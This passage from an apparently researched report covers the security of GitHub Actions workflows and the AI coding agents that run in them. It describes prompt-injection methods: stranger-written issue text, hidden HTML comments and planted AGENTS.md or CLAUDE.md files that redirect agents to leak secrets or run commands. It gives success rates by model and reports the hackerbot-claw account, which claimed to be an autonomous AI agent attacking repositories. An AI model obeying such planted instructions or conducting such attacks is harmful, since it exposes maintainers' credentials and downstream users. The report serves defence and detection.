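Another 327 workflows used the privileged trigger `pull_request_target`. Only 55% of these restricted who could trigger them, leaving about 147 open to anyone. Ogenrwot and colleagues took the snapshot in early October, before the date GitHub had set for blocking this trigger by default. The figures come from the workflow files, not from observed runs, and the researchers call the flags for restricted access exploratory.

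### Following untrusted text through a workflow

A workflow that accepts text from outsiders is exploitable only if that text reaches a sensitive place, called a sink. Taint analysis checks for this without running the workflow. It marks every value an outsider controls as tainted, then marks whatever those values flow into. If a tainted value reaches a sink without an effective check on the way, the analysis reports a flaw.

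Wang and colleagues published a tool of this kind, TaintAWI, in May 2026. They illustrate it with a workflow from OpenAI's own Codex repository that labelled new issues:

1. The issue's title and body come from a stranger, so the tool marks them as tainted.
2. The workflow inserts both into the prompt for Codex. The prompt is a sink, because Codex can act on instructions in it.
3. The tool marks Codex's answer as tainted as well, on the assumption that a tainted prompt can influence anything in the answer.
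4. A second job reads the answer, and its script changes the labels on the issue, which is another sink.
5. The tool checks whether an outsider can start the workflow at all. A setting allowed every user, so the tool reports the paths.

The assumption about the model's answer is necessary because a model can obey an instruction without copying any of its words. It is also the part of the method most likely to overstate the danger, because the tool cannot tell whether the model would obey.

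TaintAWI also needs a list of which settings of an action end up in a prompt. A language model identified these settings for 1,033 AI-related actions from their documentation and code, and its results matched the researchers' own reading for 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 actions. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions had a built-in way to restrict who could start them.

They then analysed 13,392 workflows that call such actions, from 10,792 repositories. In 881 of these, text written by an outsider could reach an agent's prompt, or reach a later script through a model's answer. An effective check blocked the path in 362 of them, and the tool reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed the reports by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable and 23 to be false alarms. In 429 of the 496, the path began with the title or body of an issue.

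Most of the checks were built into the actions rather than added by the people who wrote the workflows. Of the 881 workflows, 335 relied at least partly on a built-in check, and only 56 had an effective one that their author had added. Comparing the confirmed cases with the number of workflows that call each action shows the effect. The percentages are calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts.

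| Action | Workflows that call it | Judged exploitable | Share | Built-in limit on who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| GitHub AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Codex | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Claude Code (base version) | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |

Claude's action is by far the most popular but has one of the lowest case counts. Almost four fifths of the cases involve GitHub's AI Inference, the action in the `summary.yml` template. It sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, so the risk comes from what the next step does with that answer. People use the actions for different jobs, which must explain some of the difference in case counts, but the default settings probably explain much of it.

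These results also help explain why the two datasets differ. In GHAgentCI, 85% of workflows triggered by issues or comments restrict access, whereas only 41% of the 881 workflows in the taint study had an effective check. The GHAgentCI percentages cover twelve named agents and leave out general-purpose AI actions, which seems to exclude GitHub AI Inference. The taint study found workflows by searching for calls to actions, so it would miss many that start an agent from the command line. According to Ogenrwot and colleagues, 27.6% of newly agentic workflows did this in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7.3% in the second quarter of 2025.

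Of the 496 cases, 343 were previously unknown. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of these, in repositories that had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or had run the workflow successfully. For 102 of the 187, the repository had no private way to report a vulnerability, so the researchers first asked the maintainers to provide one. They formally reported the other 85. They received 26 answers, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. The other two, in repositories belonging to OpenAI and Google, are listed as acknowledged. The low response rate is weak evidence of whether the findings were right, since many small projects have nobody watching for such reports.

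### Whether the attacks work on live repositories

Wang and colleagues judged workflows exploitable by reviewing them, but a live attack also depends on things that a workflow file doesn't show. The model has to follow the stranger's instruction, the job has to hold a useful credential, and the runner's sandbox and network rules have to let the result out. The researchers acknowledge that a repository's policies, missing secrets or failed runs may make some paths hard to exploit. Their definition of "exploitable" is also broad, and includes making a workflow apply the wrong label as well as making it run a command. Only four of the 496 cases involved sending data out over the network.

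In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on real GitHub runners. Their program creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow from an AI company, submits an attack as an outside contributor would, and checks what changed. Of the 69 attack methods they tried, 14 succeeded. This partly supports the sceptics, but 14 in 69 is not an estimate of how many of the 496 cases would work, because the researchers deliberately included attacks that the sandbox was bound to block and tested different workflows from those in the taint study.

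Six of the nine models tested, including all three Claude models and GPT-5.4, never followed instructions placed in the text of a pull request or issue. GPT-4o mini and two of Google's smaller Gemini models sometimes did. The models were much less resistant when the instructions were in a project instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, that arrived with the contributor's changes. The agent's software loads these files as guidance from the maintainers. Seven of the nine models followed them in both tests, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both times. Two of these attacks also worked in all five attempts on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the weakness isn't specific to GitHub.

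The results challenge the sceptics' view because at least one serious attack succeeded on a real runner against each of the four AI companies' tools. They also suggest that scans of workflow files can understate the danger. TaintAWI starts from event data such as titles, comments and branch names, so its starting points don't include an instruction file in a contributor's branch or an issue that the agent fetches itself. Wang and colleagues found 13 real flaws in a sample of 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not.

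Isbarov and colleagues also tested the same 69 attacks in three environments that simulate an agent's tools. Two of these missed all 14 attacks that had worked. The third missed 10 and wrongly predicted that 8 of the blocked attacks would succeed. This is direct evidence only about simulation, but taint analysis also leaves out the real runner.

GitInject changed the trigger of Google's workflow to `pull_request_target` to give it access to secrets, but only about 3.5% of the agentic workflows in GHAgentCI use that trigger. It ran each scenario five times, which is too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally, and newer versions of the models have since been released. For now, the 496 cases are best treated as workflows that lack a check they should have, and it is unknown how many of them a stranger could use to do serious harm.

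For the copied templates, this would take little work to find out. The 93 copies of the old `summary.yml` have the same flaw in the same place, so testing the template in a temporary repository, with the model it calls, would answer most of the question for all of them. Only the differences between the repositories' settings would still need checking.

### Flaws in the vendors' own repositories

Novee, the firm behind the June scan of ordinary workflow flaws, also reported live attacks on workflows that run AI agents. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports the firm's finding that a single malicious issue could compromise workflows in the three companies' own repositories, which ran the agents in their default configurations. Novee presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable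 to malicious GitHub issues* adds that the firm found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

Elad Meged, who led the work, traced the flaws to the harness, the software that turns a model's output into commands and decides which ones to allow. One part of the harness would approve an action as safe, and a later part would rely on that approval in a setting where it no longer applied. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, 2026). If that is right, a project that copies the configuration copies the weakness, even if its maintainers review every line of the workflow.

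Help Net Security concludes that any organisation running one of these agents "out of the box" has the same exposure. That seems too broad, because the actions for Claude Code and Codex block users without write access unless the project changes a setting. The figure of 100 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar the configurations were. It is small compared with the roughly 30,300 workflow files referring to Claude's action that Isbarov and colleagues found in a GitHub search in September 2026, although an attack on a few widely used projects could do serious damage.

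All three companies responded, but not all of their fixes reach the copied workflows. Anthropic released several patches to Claude Code, and Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs unsupervised, so other projects get these protections when they update the software. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and warned in its documentation that `AGENTS.md` can contain untrusted text. Underhill notes that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable. They would have to read the warning and change their own files.

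### Who made the copies

These studies show that configurations are copied, which supports only part of Novee's claim, reported by SecurityWeek in June, that agentic coding had spread insecure patterns across millions of repositories. None of the 93 copies of GitHub's template, the variants of Google's example or Novee's 100 repositories comes with a record of who added the file. A coding agent asked to "summarise new issues with AI" might well write something close to the official template, and a person who chose the template from GitHub's collection would end up with the same text.

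A single decision sometimes changes the workflows in many repositories. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that Copilot setup workflows were removed together from 33 repositories belonging to Pulumi, a maker of infrastructure tools, and that agentic workflows were removed from 32 repositories of packages for the statistics language R on 13 September 2026. Maintainers can add a workflow to that many repositories just as quickly, with or without an agent, and any flaw in it would appear in all of them on the same day.

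An agent's signature on one of the commits that added the 93 copies would be reasonable evidence that the agent took part in that commit, though a missing signature would prove little.

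## How attackers exploit the same flaw in many repositories

An attacker who finds one unsafe workflow can often find others by searching for the same lines. Every repository keeps its workflows in the same folder, so a code search for a known pattern returns a list of candidates within seconds. Novee built its June scan in much the same way. Okta, which makes login software, calls the hunt for repositories that use `pull_request_target` the "attack du jour" for 2026.

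Repetition also changes what an attack costs. Suppose that finding a flaw and preparing a working attack costs D, each attempt costs c, the attempt succeeds in a share p of the n repositories tried, and each success is worth v to the attacker. The campaign pays off when

```
n × (p × v − c) > D
```

When many projects have the same flaw, an attacker can develop one exploit and try it on all of them. If each project had its own flaw, a single victim would have to make that work worthwhile. Each attempt takes almost no money or effort because a program can open issues and pull requests for free, so the attack may be worthwhile even if very few attempts succeed. A failed attempt usually leads to nothing worse than a closed pull request and perhaps a banned account. Maintainers, however, have to find and repair the flaw separately in each project.

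### From a flawed workflow to a poisoned package

An attacker often compromises the first project only to reach the people who install its software. The attacker runs a command in a privileged job to read whatever credentials the job holds. If one of those credentials can publish to a registry, the attacker can upload a new version of the package directly. If the job has only a token that can write to the repository, the attacker may still be able to make the project's own pipeline publish a malicious version, as happened to elementary-data. The malicious version then runs on the machines of people who install it and on other projects' runners, some of which hold publishing credentials of their own.

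This chain can fail at any step. The job may hold no secret worth stealing, its token may expire before the attacker can use it, or a maintainer may notice the strange release. A campaign can therefore run commands in many repositories but poison few packages or none.

The prt-scan campaign relied on a single flaw, the misuse of `pull_request_target`, and rarely got as far as compromising a package. It began on 11 March 2026, when one account started sending small repositories malicious pull requests disguised as routine build updates. VPN Central's *New GitHub Actions attack chain hides in fake CI updates* reports that another account sent more than 475 such pull requests within 26 hours, starting on 2 April, to both major and hobby projects. Heal Security's *New GitHub Actions Attack Chain Uses Fake CI Updates to Exfiltrate Secrets* reports that the campaign compromised two npm packages,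 which is fewer than one for every 200 pull requests. There seems to be no published evidence that coding agents wrote the vulnerable workflows.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages in 2025, automated the last part of the chain. It stole credentials from machines that installed an infected package and used them to publish infected versions of other packages, so it could reach projects whose own workflows were secure. Aikido says the attackers seeded the worm through a GitHub Actions flaw. If so, one flawed workflow can be enough to start such an outbreak. Nothing in Aikido's claim suggests that an AI agent wrote the workflow.

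The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026) links attacks on npm packages from the @antv project, part of a later wave called "Mini Shai-Hulud", to the actions-cool compromise. The first point of entry was still unknown, so the wave is not evidence for or against careless workflows.

### The campaign of 1 September 2026

On 1 September 2026 somebody posted 77 malicious issues, pull requests and comments to public repositories in 43 minutes, and six more in the next two minutes. The security firm Radware found them while studying prompt injection, and by 13 October it had verified 83 items in 61 repositories. The Register reported on 29 October that the targets included Google's langextract, discord.js, the container tool podman and GitHub's documentation (summarised in Owen, 2026, *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign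 means*).

Each item contained a shell command inside an HTML comment. GitHub doesn't display these comments on the page, but any workflow that reads the item's text still receives them. The command could run only where a workflow inserted that text into a shell step, so the campaign was an attempt at script injection. The command was meant to send the job's environment variables, which often contain secrets, to the attacker.

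Radware examined the logs of real workflow runs and found evidence that the command had run in two of the 61 repositories, or about 3%. The true number may be higher if other runs left no clear trace. Radware could not determine whether the attacker then gained write access, changed any code or reached anyone downstream. This low share would fit an attacker who checked few of the workflows beforehand, because posting to 61 repositories takes less effort than reading their workflow files.

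The posts came from 74 accounts. Many had genuine development histories, so Radware thinks a single attacker probably took them over. The operation used almost one account per post, so the accounts may have been its most expensive part.

The two cases are evidence that script injection still works on some public projects five years after the first warnings. Radware's findings cover the posts and the runs but don't indicate who wrote the workflows, so the cases are not evidence about coding agents.

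Attacks on AI agents don't yet seem to come in bulk like this. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), two of the Radware researchers, Nakibly and Babo, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They excluded shell commands aimed at ordinary workflows, such as those in the September campaign. They found only 43 attacks on somebody else's agent, in 32 repositories, or about one attack per 3.3 million items. Nine of the attacks named tools or output fields that appear only in the project's workflow definitions, so the attacker must have read the workflow first.

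The difference may come from the target, since a shell runs a given command in much the same way everywhere, whereas an agent's response depends on its model, instructions and tools. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. The study counted only text that GitHub hides from human readers, so it missed any attack written in visible text. If more projects copy the same agent templates, as with GitHub's `summary.yml`, a single prompt could become worth reusing.

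### hackerbot-claw

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven repositories through their workflows. In its profile, the account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Pillar Security lists the model as the account's own claim. The account also claimed to have scanned 47,391 repositories, according to SC Media.

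Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reconstructed the attacks from pull requests and build logs for StepSecurity, which sells protection against attacks of this kind.

| Repository | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| avelino/awesome-go | Privileged trigger that ran a fork's code | Code ran, and the attacker stole a token that could write |
| project-akri/akri | Comment command open to anyone, which ran a fork's script | Code ran |
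| microsoft/ai-discovery-agent | Branch name pasted into a shell command | Code probably ran |
| DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner | File names pasted into a shell command | Code probably ran |
| ambient-code/platform | Replaced instruction file for an AI reviewer | Failed |
| aquasecurity/trivy | Privileged trigger that ran a fork's code | Attacker took over the repository |
| RustPython/RustPython | Branch name pasted into a shell command | Part of the command ran, then failed |

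Sharma's post gives the number of successes as four, five and six in different places. The detailed results support three confirmed cases and two likely ones. The evidence for the likely ones is indirect, such as a step that took more than two and a half minutes when it should have taken milliseconds.

Datadog is less alarmed about its own case and wrote that the campaign validated controls the company already had. Both accounts could be right, because an attacker can run a command in a job without finding anything valuable there. Datadog's team still deployed emergency fixes within nine hours.

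The attacker opened six pull requests over 18 hours against awesome-go, a list of Go software with more than 140,000 stars. The first four failed for technical reasons and the last two worked. A human attacker with other targets might have given up, but an automated one loses very little by trying again.

The attack on ambient-code was the only one aimed at an AI agent. The workflow let any GitHub user start a Claude review of their pull request, and the review loaded the project's instruction file from the attacker's branch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted instructions in both attempts and warned the maintainers. The workflow also limited Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting, so the attack would probably have failed even if Claude had followed the instructions.

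The campaign was novel because the attacker delivered the same malicious program in a different way at almost every target, to suit the workflow there. If an AI agent did this unaided, as the account claimed, then AI agents reduce the effort of adapting an attack (the D in the formula), and similar flaws become nearly as useful to an attacker as exact copies.

It is unclear what role AI played in creating the targeted workflows. Sharma doesn't identify who wrote any of the seven. An advisory on the Openwall mailing list (2026) describes the targets as workflows with privileged triggers, code from forks and unchecked input in shell scripts. These patterns all predate coding agents.

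### Campaigns that plant their own workflows

In May 2026 the Megalodon campaign also spread through workflow files, but the attackers wrote the files themselves. On 18 May, between 11:36 and 17:48 UTC, they pushed 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories, about one commit every four seconds. Kowatek's *Megalodon GitHub Attack Targets 5,561 Repos with Malicious CI/CD Workflows* quotes SafeDep, the security firm that uncovered the campaign, as saying that the attackers used compromised personal access tokens or deploy keys, credentials that let a program write to a repository. They gave the commits author names such as "build-bot" to look like routine maintenance. StepSecurity adds that the campaign targeted repositories with weak branch protection, where a change can go straight into the main version without review.

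Most of the planted files added a workflow that ran on every push and pull request. SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack* describes a second version that replaced existing files and ran only when someone started it by hand. Both versions searched for secrets. In at least one case, the attack reached a package registry without a stolen publishing password. TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack* reports that the npm package of the chat platform Tiledesk was among those inadvertently published from a poisoned repository.

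Megalodon did not exploit a flawed workflow, so the question of whether an AI agent wrote one does not apply. An outsider with a valid token can add a malicious file to a repository even if its existing workflows have no flaws. The campaign is relevant to workflow security, but its 5,561 repositories should not be included in a count of misconfigurations, whether made by people or AI agents.

Larger campaigns followed in the autumn. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) describes a malicious workflow that affected tens of thousands of repositories, including some of Uber's. The November campaign that Aikido named in *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* began with hijacked accounts. According to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*, GitHub had issued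 some of the stolen tokens to the app of Fly.io, a hosting company, so that it could act for its users.

wfx-loot also reused an earlier attacker's work. In more than 100 repositories it inserted its script into workflow files belonging to GhostAction, a campaign of the month before, as Help Net Security reports, although Aikido thinks that different people were behind the two campaigns. Those owners had evidently not removed the first intruder's file when the second arrived. Of the pull requests that the wfx-loot attacker opened to test the stolen tokens, 92% were still open when Aikido counted them.

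A token that leaks from a badly configured job in one project may let an attacker plant a workflow in every other project the token's owner can write to. About a sixth of the wfx-loot test requests went to repositories that the hijacked account did not own. No published count separates credentials leaked by workflows from those stolen in other ways, such as phishing.

### Reach and damage

Attack campaigns usually harm far fewer repositories than they target, but the number targeted is easy to count and makes a good headline.

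| Campaign (2026) | Way in | Repositories reached | Known successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hackerbot-claw | Flawed workflows | 7 attacked | 5 confirmed or likely | 71% |
| 1 September | Flawed workflows | 61 | 2 | 3% |
| Megalodon | Stolen credentials | 5,561 given a malicious commit | Number of thefts unknown | Unknown |
| wfx-loot | Stolen credentials | 61,764 tested | More than 1,800 where the script ran | 3% |

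Hackerbot-claw appears to have picked its seven targets from a much longer list, so its 71% success rate doesn't mean that it was more than twenty times as effective as the September attacker. Measured against the 47,391 repositories it claimed to have scanned, its success rate was about 0.01%. If Novee's figure of 1% exploitable held for those repositories, the bot would have passed over several hundred more, though the figure is doubtful here because Novee looked only at prominent repositories. The bot may have missed exploitable repositories, run out of time or exaggerated the scan.

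The number of known successes is also a minimum. The wfx-loot attacker reversed each change within a minute and deleted the run and its logs, and nobody outside a company can see what happened in its private repositories. However, a run that sent out its secrets did not necessarily lead to a poisoned release. The published total for Megalodon counts repositories that received the commit, some of which may have had no secrets to steal.

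A single victim can matter a great deal, which neither count measures. Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that thousands of organisations use in their pipelines, was one of hackerbot-claw's seven targets. The attacker was using a stolen token nineteen minutes after their code ran there. They used it to make the repository private, delete years of releases and push a suspicious file to the scanner's extension for a popular code editor. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, removed the file and restored the repository.

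Attackers also compromised trivy-action, the component through which other projects run the scanner. The compromise shows how valuable such a repository is to them, whether or not they got in with credentials from the February theft. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* found that they had moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 release tags to code that stole credentials. That code ran before the real scanner, so the affected workflows appeared to finish normally.

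## Finding misconfigured workflows

Attackers find unsafe workflows by searching public code for known patterns, and maintainers can search their own repositories in much the same way. The usual tool is a static scanner, which looks for flaws in a workflow file without running it. Most scanners take less than a second per file, but they differ widely in what they report, and they are weakest at finding flaws that involve more than one file.

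### How a static scanner works

A scanner first parses the YAML file into a tree in which the workflow contains jobs, the jobs contain steps, and every item has a line number. It also has to parse the `${{ }}` expressions, which YAML treats as ordinary text. Then it applies its rules, each of which describes a pattern in the tree. For example, a rule for script injection checks the expressions in every `run` command against a list of values that outsiders control. When a rule matches, the scanner reports the rule's name and the file, line and column of the match, and zizmor adds a confidence level.

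This invented workflow lets people label an issue by commenting on it:

```yaml
name: Label on request
on: issue_comment
jobs:
  label:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - run: echo "${{ github.event.comment.body }}"
      - env:
          COMMENT: ${{ github.event.comment.body }}
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
        run: ./scripts/label.sh
```

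The last step runs a script from the project's own repository, which begins like this:

```bash
eval "set -- $COMMENT"
```

Based on *Audit Rules* and zizmor's *Release Notes*, a current version of zizmor should report four security problems. It may also report minor problems, such as a missing limit on simultaneous runs.

| Line | Rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | `excessive-permissions` | No `permissions` lines, so the token's power depends on the repository's settings |
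| 7 | `unpinned-uses` | The checkout action is called by a movable tag |
| 7 | `artipacked` | The checkout step leaves the token on disk (lower severity from version 6 of the action) |
| 8 | `template-injection` | GitHub pastes a stranger's comment into a shell command |

The most serious remaining flaw is the script's use of `eval`, which runs text as a shell command. The script's author used it so that `"good first issue"` in quotation marks would count as one label, but a comment such as `/label bug; curl ...` would also run whatever follows the semicolon. Lines 9 to 12 look fine because the workflow passes the comment to the script through an environment variable, which is the recommended safe pattern. If a maintainer fixed all four findings and scanned again, the result should be clean, but a stranger could still run commands with a token that can edit the project's issues.

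A scanner also has to be able to read the file. For *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits ran zizmor on 41,253 workflows from 6,612 popular repositories, and it crashed on 45. Some crashes came from YAML anchors, which let an author name a piece of a file and reuse it further down. Only 43 of the workflows used anchors, but these included files from Bitcoin Core and the home automation project Home Assistant. Other workflows failed because zizmor rejected the whole file over an unusual but valid value, such as a timeout of half a minute. The maintainers have fixed these bugs. Some of the anchor bugs were harder to notice than a crash because they made zizmor misread a value without warning.

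### Nine scanners on the same workflows

Fares and colleagues compared nine open-source scanners, chosen from 30 candidates because they were maintained and could run locally. The researchers grouped the scanners' combined 83 rules into ten weaknesses, including the misconfigurations described earlier as well as hard-coded secrets, outdated components and conditions that are always true. Five of the nine scanners' maintainers replied when asked to check the grouping, and all agreed with it.

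Four of the scanners are general. zizmor has rules for all ten weaknesses, poutine for seven, and actionlint and scorecard for five each. The others are narrower. Semgrep checks for injection and dangerous triggers, ggshield checks for exposed secrets, and frizbee, pinny and scharf check only for unpinned dependencies. Most of actionlint's 36 rules concern syntax that GitHub's runners may misinterpret, which causes broken builds more often than security breaches.

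The researchers ran all nine tools on 2,722 workflows from 388 popular repositories owned by nine large technology companies. The table shows how many problems the broader tools reported. A dash means the tool has no rule for that weakness.

| Weakness | actionlint | poutine | scorecard | Semgrep | zizmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 31 | 107 | 5 | 255 | 1,778 |
| Privileged triggers | – | 201 | 16 | 15 | 196 |
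| Excessive permissions | 24 | 47 | 2,349 | – | 2,296 |
| Artifact integrity | – | 125 | – | – | 3,620 |
| Unpinned dependencies | – | – | 11,347 | – | 2,003 |

Most of the disagreement comes from how each tool defines a problem. zizmor reports almost any expression placed inside a command, while poutine reports only a few patterns that its rules classify as high-risk. scorecard reports any workflow without top-level `permissions` lines, while poutine checks permissions only in risky situations, such as workflows that outsiders can trigger. Even similar totals can be misleading. poutine and zizmor each report about 200 privileged triggers, but zizmor reports the trigger wherever it appears, and poutine reports it only where it occurs together with something dangerous.

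Of the three pinning tools, frizbee found 8,020 unpinned dependencies, pinny 9,811 and scharf 10,202. The counts differ because frizbee ignores actions that follow a project's main branch, arguably the least stable kind of reference, and scharf counts commented-out lines.

To check the tools' reports, two researchers labelled 54 of the workflows by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 448 weaknesses, 330 of them unpinned dependencies. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that were correct, and recall is the share of the real weaknesses that the tool found.

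| Scanner | Scored on | Precision | Recall | Median seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | Seven weaknesses it shares with poutine | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| poutine | The same seven | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| scorecard | Injection, permissions, triggers | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Semgrep | Injection | 0.73 | 0.57 | 28.31 |
| actionlint | Its five weaknesses | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| ggshield | Exposed secrets | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
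| scorecard | Unpinned dependencies | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| scharf | Unpinned dependencies | 0.99 | 0.90 | under 0.01 |
| pinny | Unpinned dependencies | 0.99 | 0.87 | under 0.01 |
| frizbee | Unpinned dependencies | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| zizmor | Unpinned dependencies | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The tools are very reliable at finding unpinned dependencies, as expected, since this mostly requires checking whether a reference ends in a commit hash. The other weaknesses are harder to detect. The sample contains 71 weaknesses of the seven kinds that both poutine and zizmor look for. The published rates imply that zizmor found about 42 of them and raised roughly 140 false alarms, while poutine found about 8 and raised about 6.

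These scores are rough. The sample has only three privileged triggers and four exposed secrets, so ggshield's recall of 0.25 means it found one of the four secrets. The labels are also broad. One of the paper's examples of injection is a value entered by the person who starts the workflow manually, and on GitHub that person already needs write access. A tool that ignored this case would have lower recall, even though a stranger couldn't exploit it.

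The researchers also froze the scanners at versions from the first half of 2025, although the workflows date from February 2026. zizmor's low recall on pinning may be partly due to a default, dropped in version 1.20, that let workflows call GitHub's own actions by tag. zizmor also reported no components with known vulnerabilities, while poutine reported 121, possibly because zizmor's command-line version doesn't look things up online by default.

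Fares and colleagues recommend three levels of scanning. The basic level runs actionlint and poutine on every pull request and blocks the merge if either finds a problem. The second adds a pinning tool, and the third adds Semgrep for its injection rules, although it is slow. Tools with few false alarms suit a check that can block merges, because developers soon learn to ignore a check that is usually wrong.

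The basic level would miss the mistakes an agent is most likely to make when asked to "add CI". Neither tool checks pinning, and poutine does not report missing `permissions` lines in an ordinary test workflow. A project whose agents write many workflows should probably start at the second level and add scorecard or a current version of zizmor to check permissions.

### Flaws that lie between files

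According to SecurityWeek, Novee also argues that scanners miss flaws that come from how pieces are combined, because no single piece is wrong. The comparison can't test this directly, since the researchers labelled each workflow by reading its own YAML file. A flaw that arises only from the combination of two files would probably not be among the 448.

When a flaw spans two workflows, zizmor can show a maintainer which file to check, but not whether that file is safe. In the earlier example, a privileged second workflow runs a file from the first one's bundle. According to *Audit Rules*, zizmor reports any workflow that starts on `workflow_run`, so it would flag the second file without checking the first. But it would also flag the corrected version, which runs nothing from the bundle.

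zizmor treats poisoned caches in a similar way. Its rule reports release workflows that restore cached files, whoever may have written them. The Ultralytics release workflow is the kind of file the rule is meant for. A scanner can therefore catch some composition flaws from one file by assuming the worst about everything that arrives from outside it, at the cost of false alarms.

Detecting other flaws requires reading more than one file. In the invented workflow above, the dangerous line is in a shell script, which a scanner of workflow files doesn't open. zizmor also checks the definition files of composite actions, which bundle several steps for reuse, but it can't always determine who supplies their inputs. Its sample output warns only that an input "may expand into attacker-controllable code". Fares and colleagues note that current scanners mainly cover the first level of reused actions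 and not the actions that those call.

Some of the information needed to find misconfigured workflows, such as a repository's default token permissions, isn't in any file. zizmor has a rule that flags secrets used outside a protected environment, a GitHub feature that can require approval before a job gets its secrets. Its developers had to hide the rule's findings from ordinary users because the rule was so often wrong about reusable workflows.

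CodeQL, GitHub's engine for tracing data through code, has rules for workflows and might do better across files. Fares and colleagues left it out because the component that reads YAML isn't open source and they could not run the rules in their setup. They also excluded Argus, which traces outsiders' text through workflows, because nobody had maintained it for more than two years. The comparison therefore omits two of the tools best suited to testing Novee's claim.

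To follow these connections, a scanner would have to link the files before applying its rules. For the pair of workflows above, it could match the name in the `workflow_run` trigger to the first workflow, match the name of the uploaded bundle to the download step, and treat the bundle as the contributor's text. The taint analysis of agentic workflows already follows text between jobs within a file. Following it between files is harder because workflows can compute names while they run, and a third-party action may fetch a bundle without the download appearing in the workflow file.

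Novee could run current versions of zizmor, poutine and CodeQL on the workflows it confirmed as exploitable, as they were before the repairs, to find out how many of them the scanners miss.

### Auditing with language models

A language model can read the script as well as the workflow and consider what the author intended, so it might find flaws that fixed rules miss. Published tests do not yet show that it finds them reliably.

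Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026), in *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, turned GitHub's documentation into a checklist of 30 questions, six of them about security. They had four small, publicly downloadable models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 14B) answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for 95 workflows from Java projects, giving 2,850 answers per model.

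All four models agreed on 27% of the items, and three of the four agreed on another 39%. The remaining 35% were split. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.28. Agreement was 91% on whether steps were sensibly divided, but 55% on security and 33% on the single question about token permissions.

The researchers then used GPT-5 to settle the 988 split items. Its answer matched the majority in 564 of them, leaving 424. A person checked 79 of these and agreed with GPT-5 in 87% of cases. The paper's abstract describes this as an 81% reduction in manual work, but the reduction comes from reviewing a sample and leaving out the other 345 items.

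The 87% is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. On 295 answers that the researchers had checked by hand, GPT-5 was right 48% of the time, Phi-4 49%, and Llama 22%. The models often applied rules where they weren't relevant, for instance by requiring a pinned commit for a reusable workflow stored in the same repository.

All five models are well behind current ones, and they had to answer the whole checklist at once without explanation. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a current model could do. They do suggest that a model is the wrong tool for checks such as whether an action is pinned, which scharf does almost perfectly in a few milliseconds.

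In a much larger audit, *LLM-Driven CI/CD Workflow Intelligence for Cyber Systems Engineering* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to examine 75,201 configuration files from popular repositories on several CI services. The model reported 434,769 problems, about 5.8 per file, of which 79,036 concerned security. The most common was a missing time limit. No expert checked the findings, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and the researchers present the totals as the detector's output, not as a measure of how common the problems are.

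The model may have missed many problems too. It reported 27,925 unpinned actions, so it found them in at most 37% of the files Shen and colleagues examined. In Fares and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, 45 of 54 workflows had an unpinned dependency. Some of Shen and colleagues' files belong to other CI services, which don't use GitHub's actions, but that may not explain the whole gap.

Elastic, a maker of search and security software, uses a model for a narrower task. Its open-source detector reviews changes to pipeline files, mainly to catch attackers who have stolen a developer's account. It works in four steps:

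1. It selects the changed files that matter to CI/CD, such as workflows, build scripts and lists of dependencies, and takes up to 10,000 characters of changes from each. The limit applies per file so that an attacker can't push a malicious line out of view by padding a different file.
2. More than 50 text patterns search the changes for warning signs, such as `pull_request_target` or a password encoded twice to keep it out of the logs.
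3. Claude receives the warning signs, the changes, and information about the author and the commit. It returns a verdict with a severity, a level of confidence and its reasons.
4. The workflow reports the verdict and can block the pull request if the severity is high enough.

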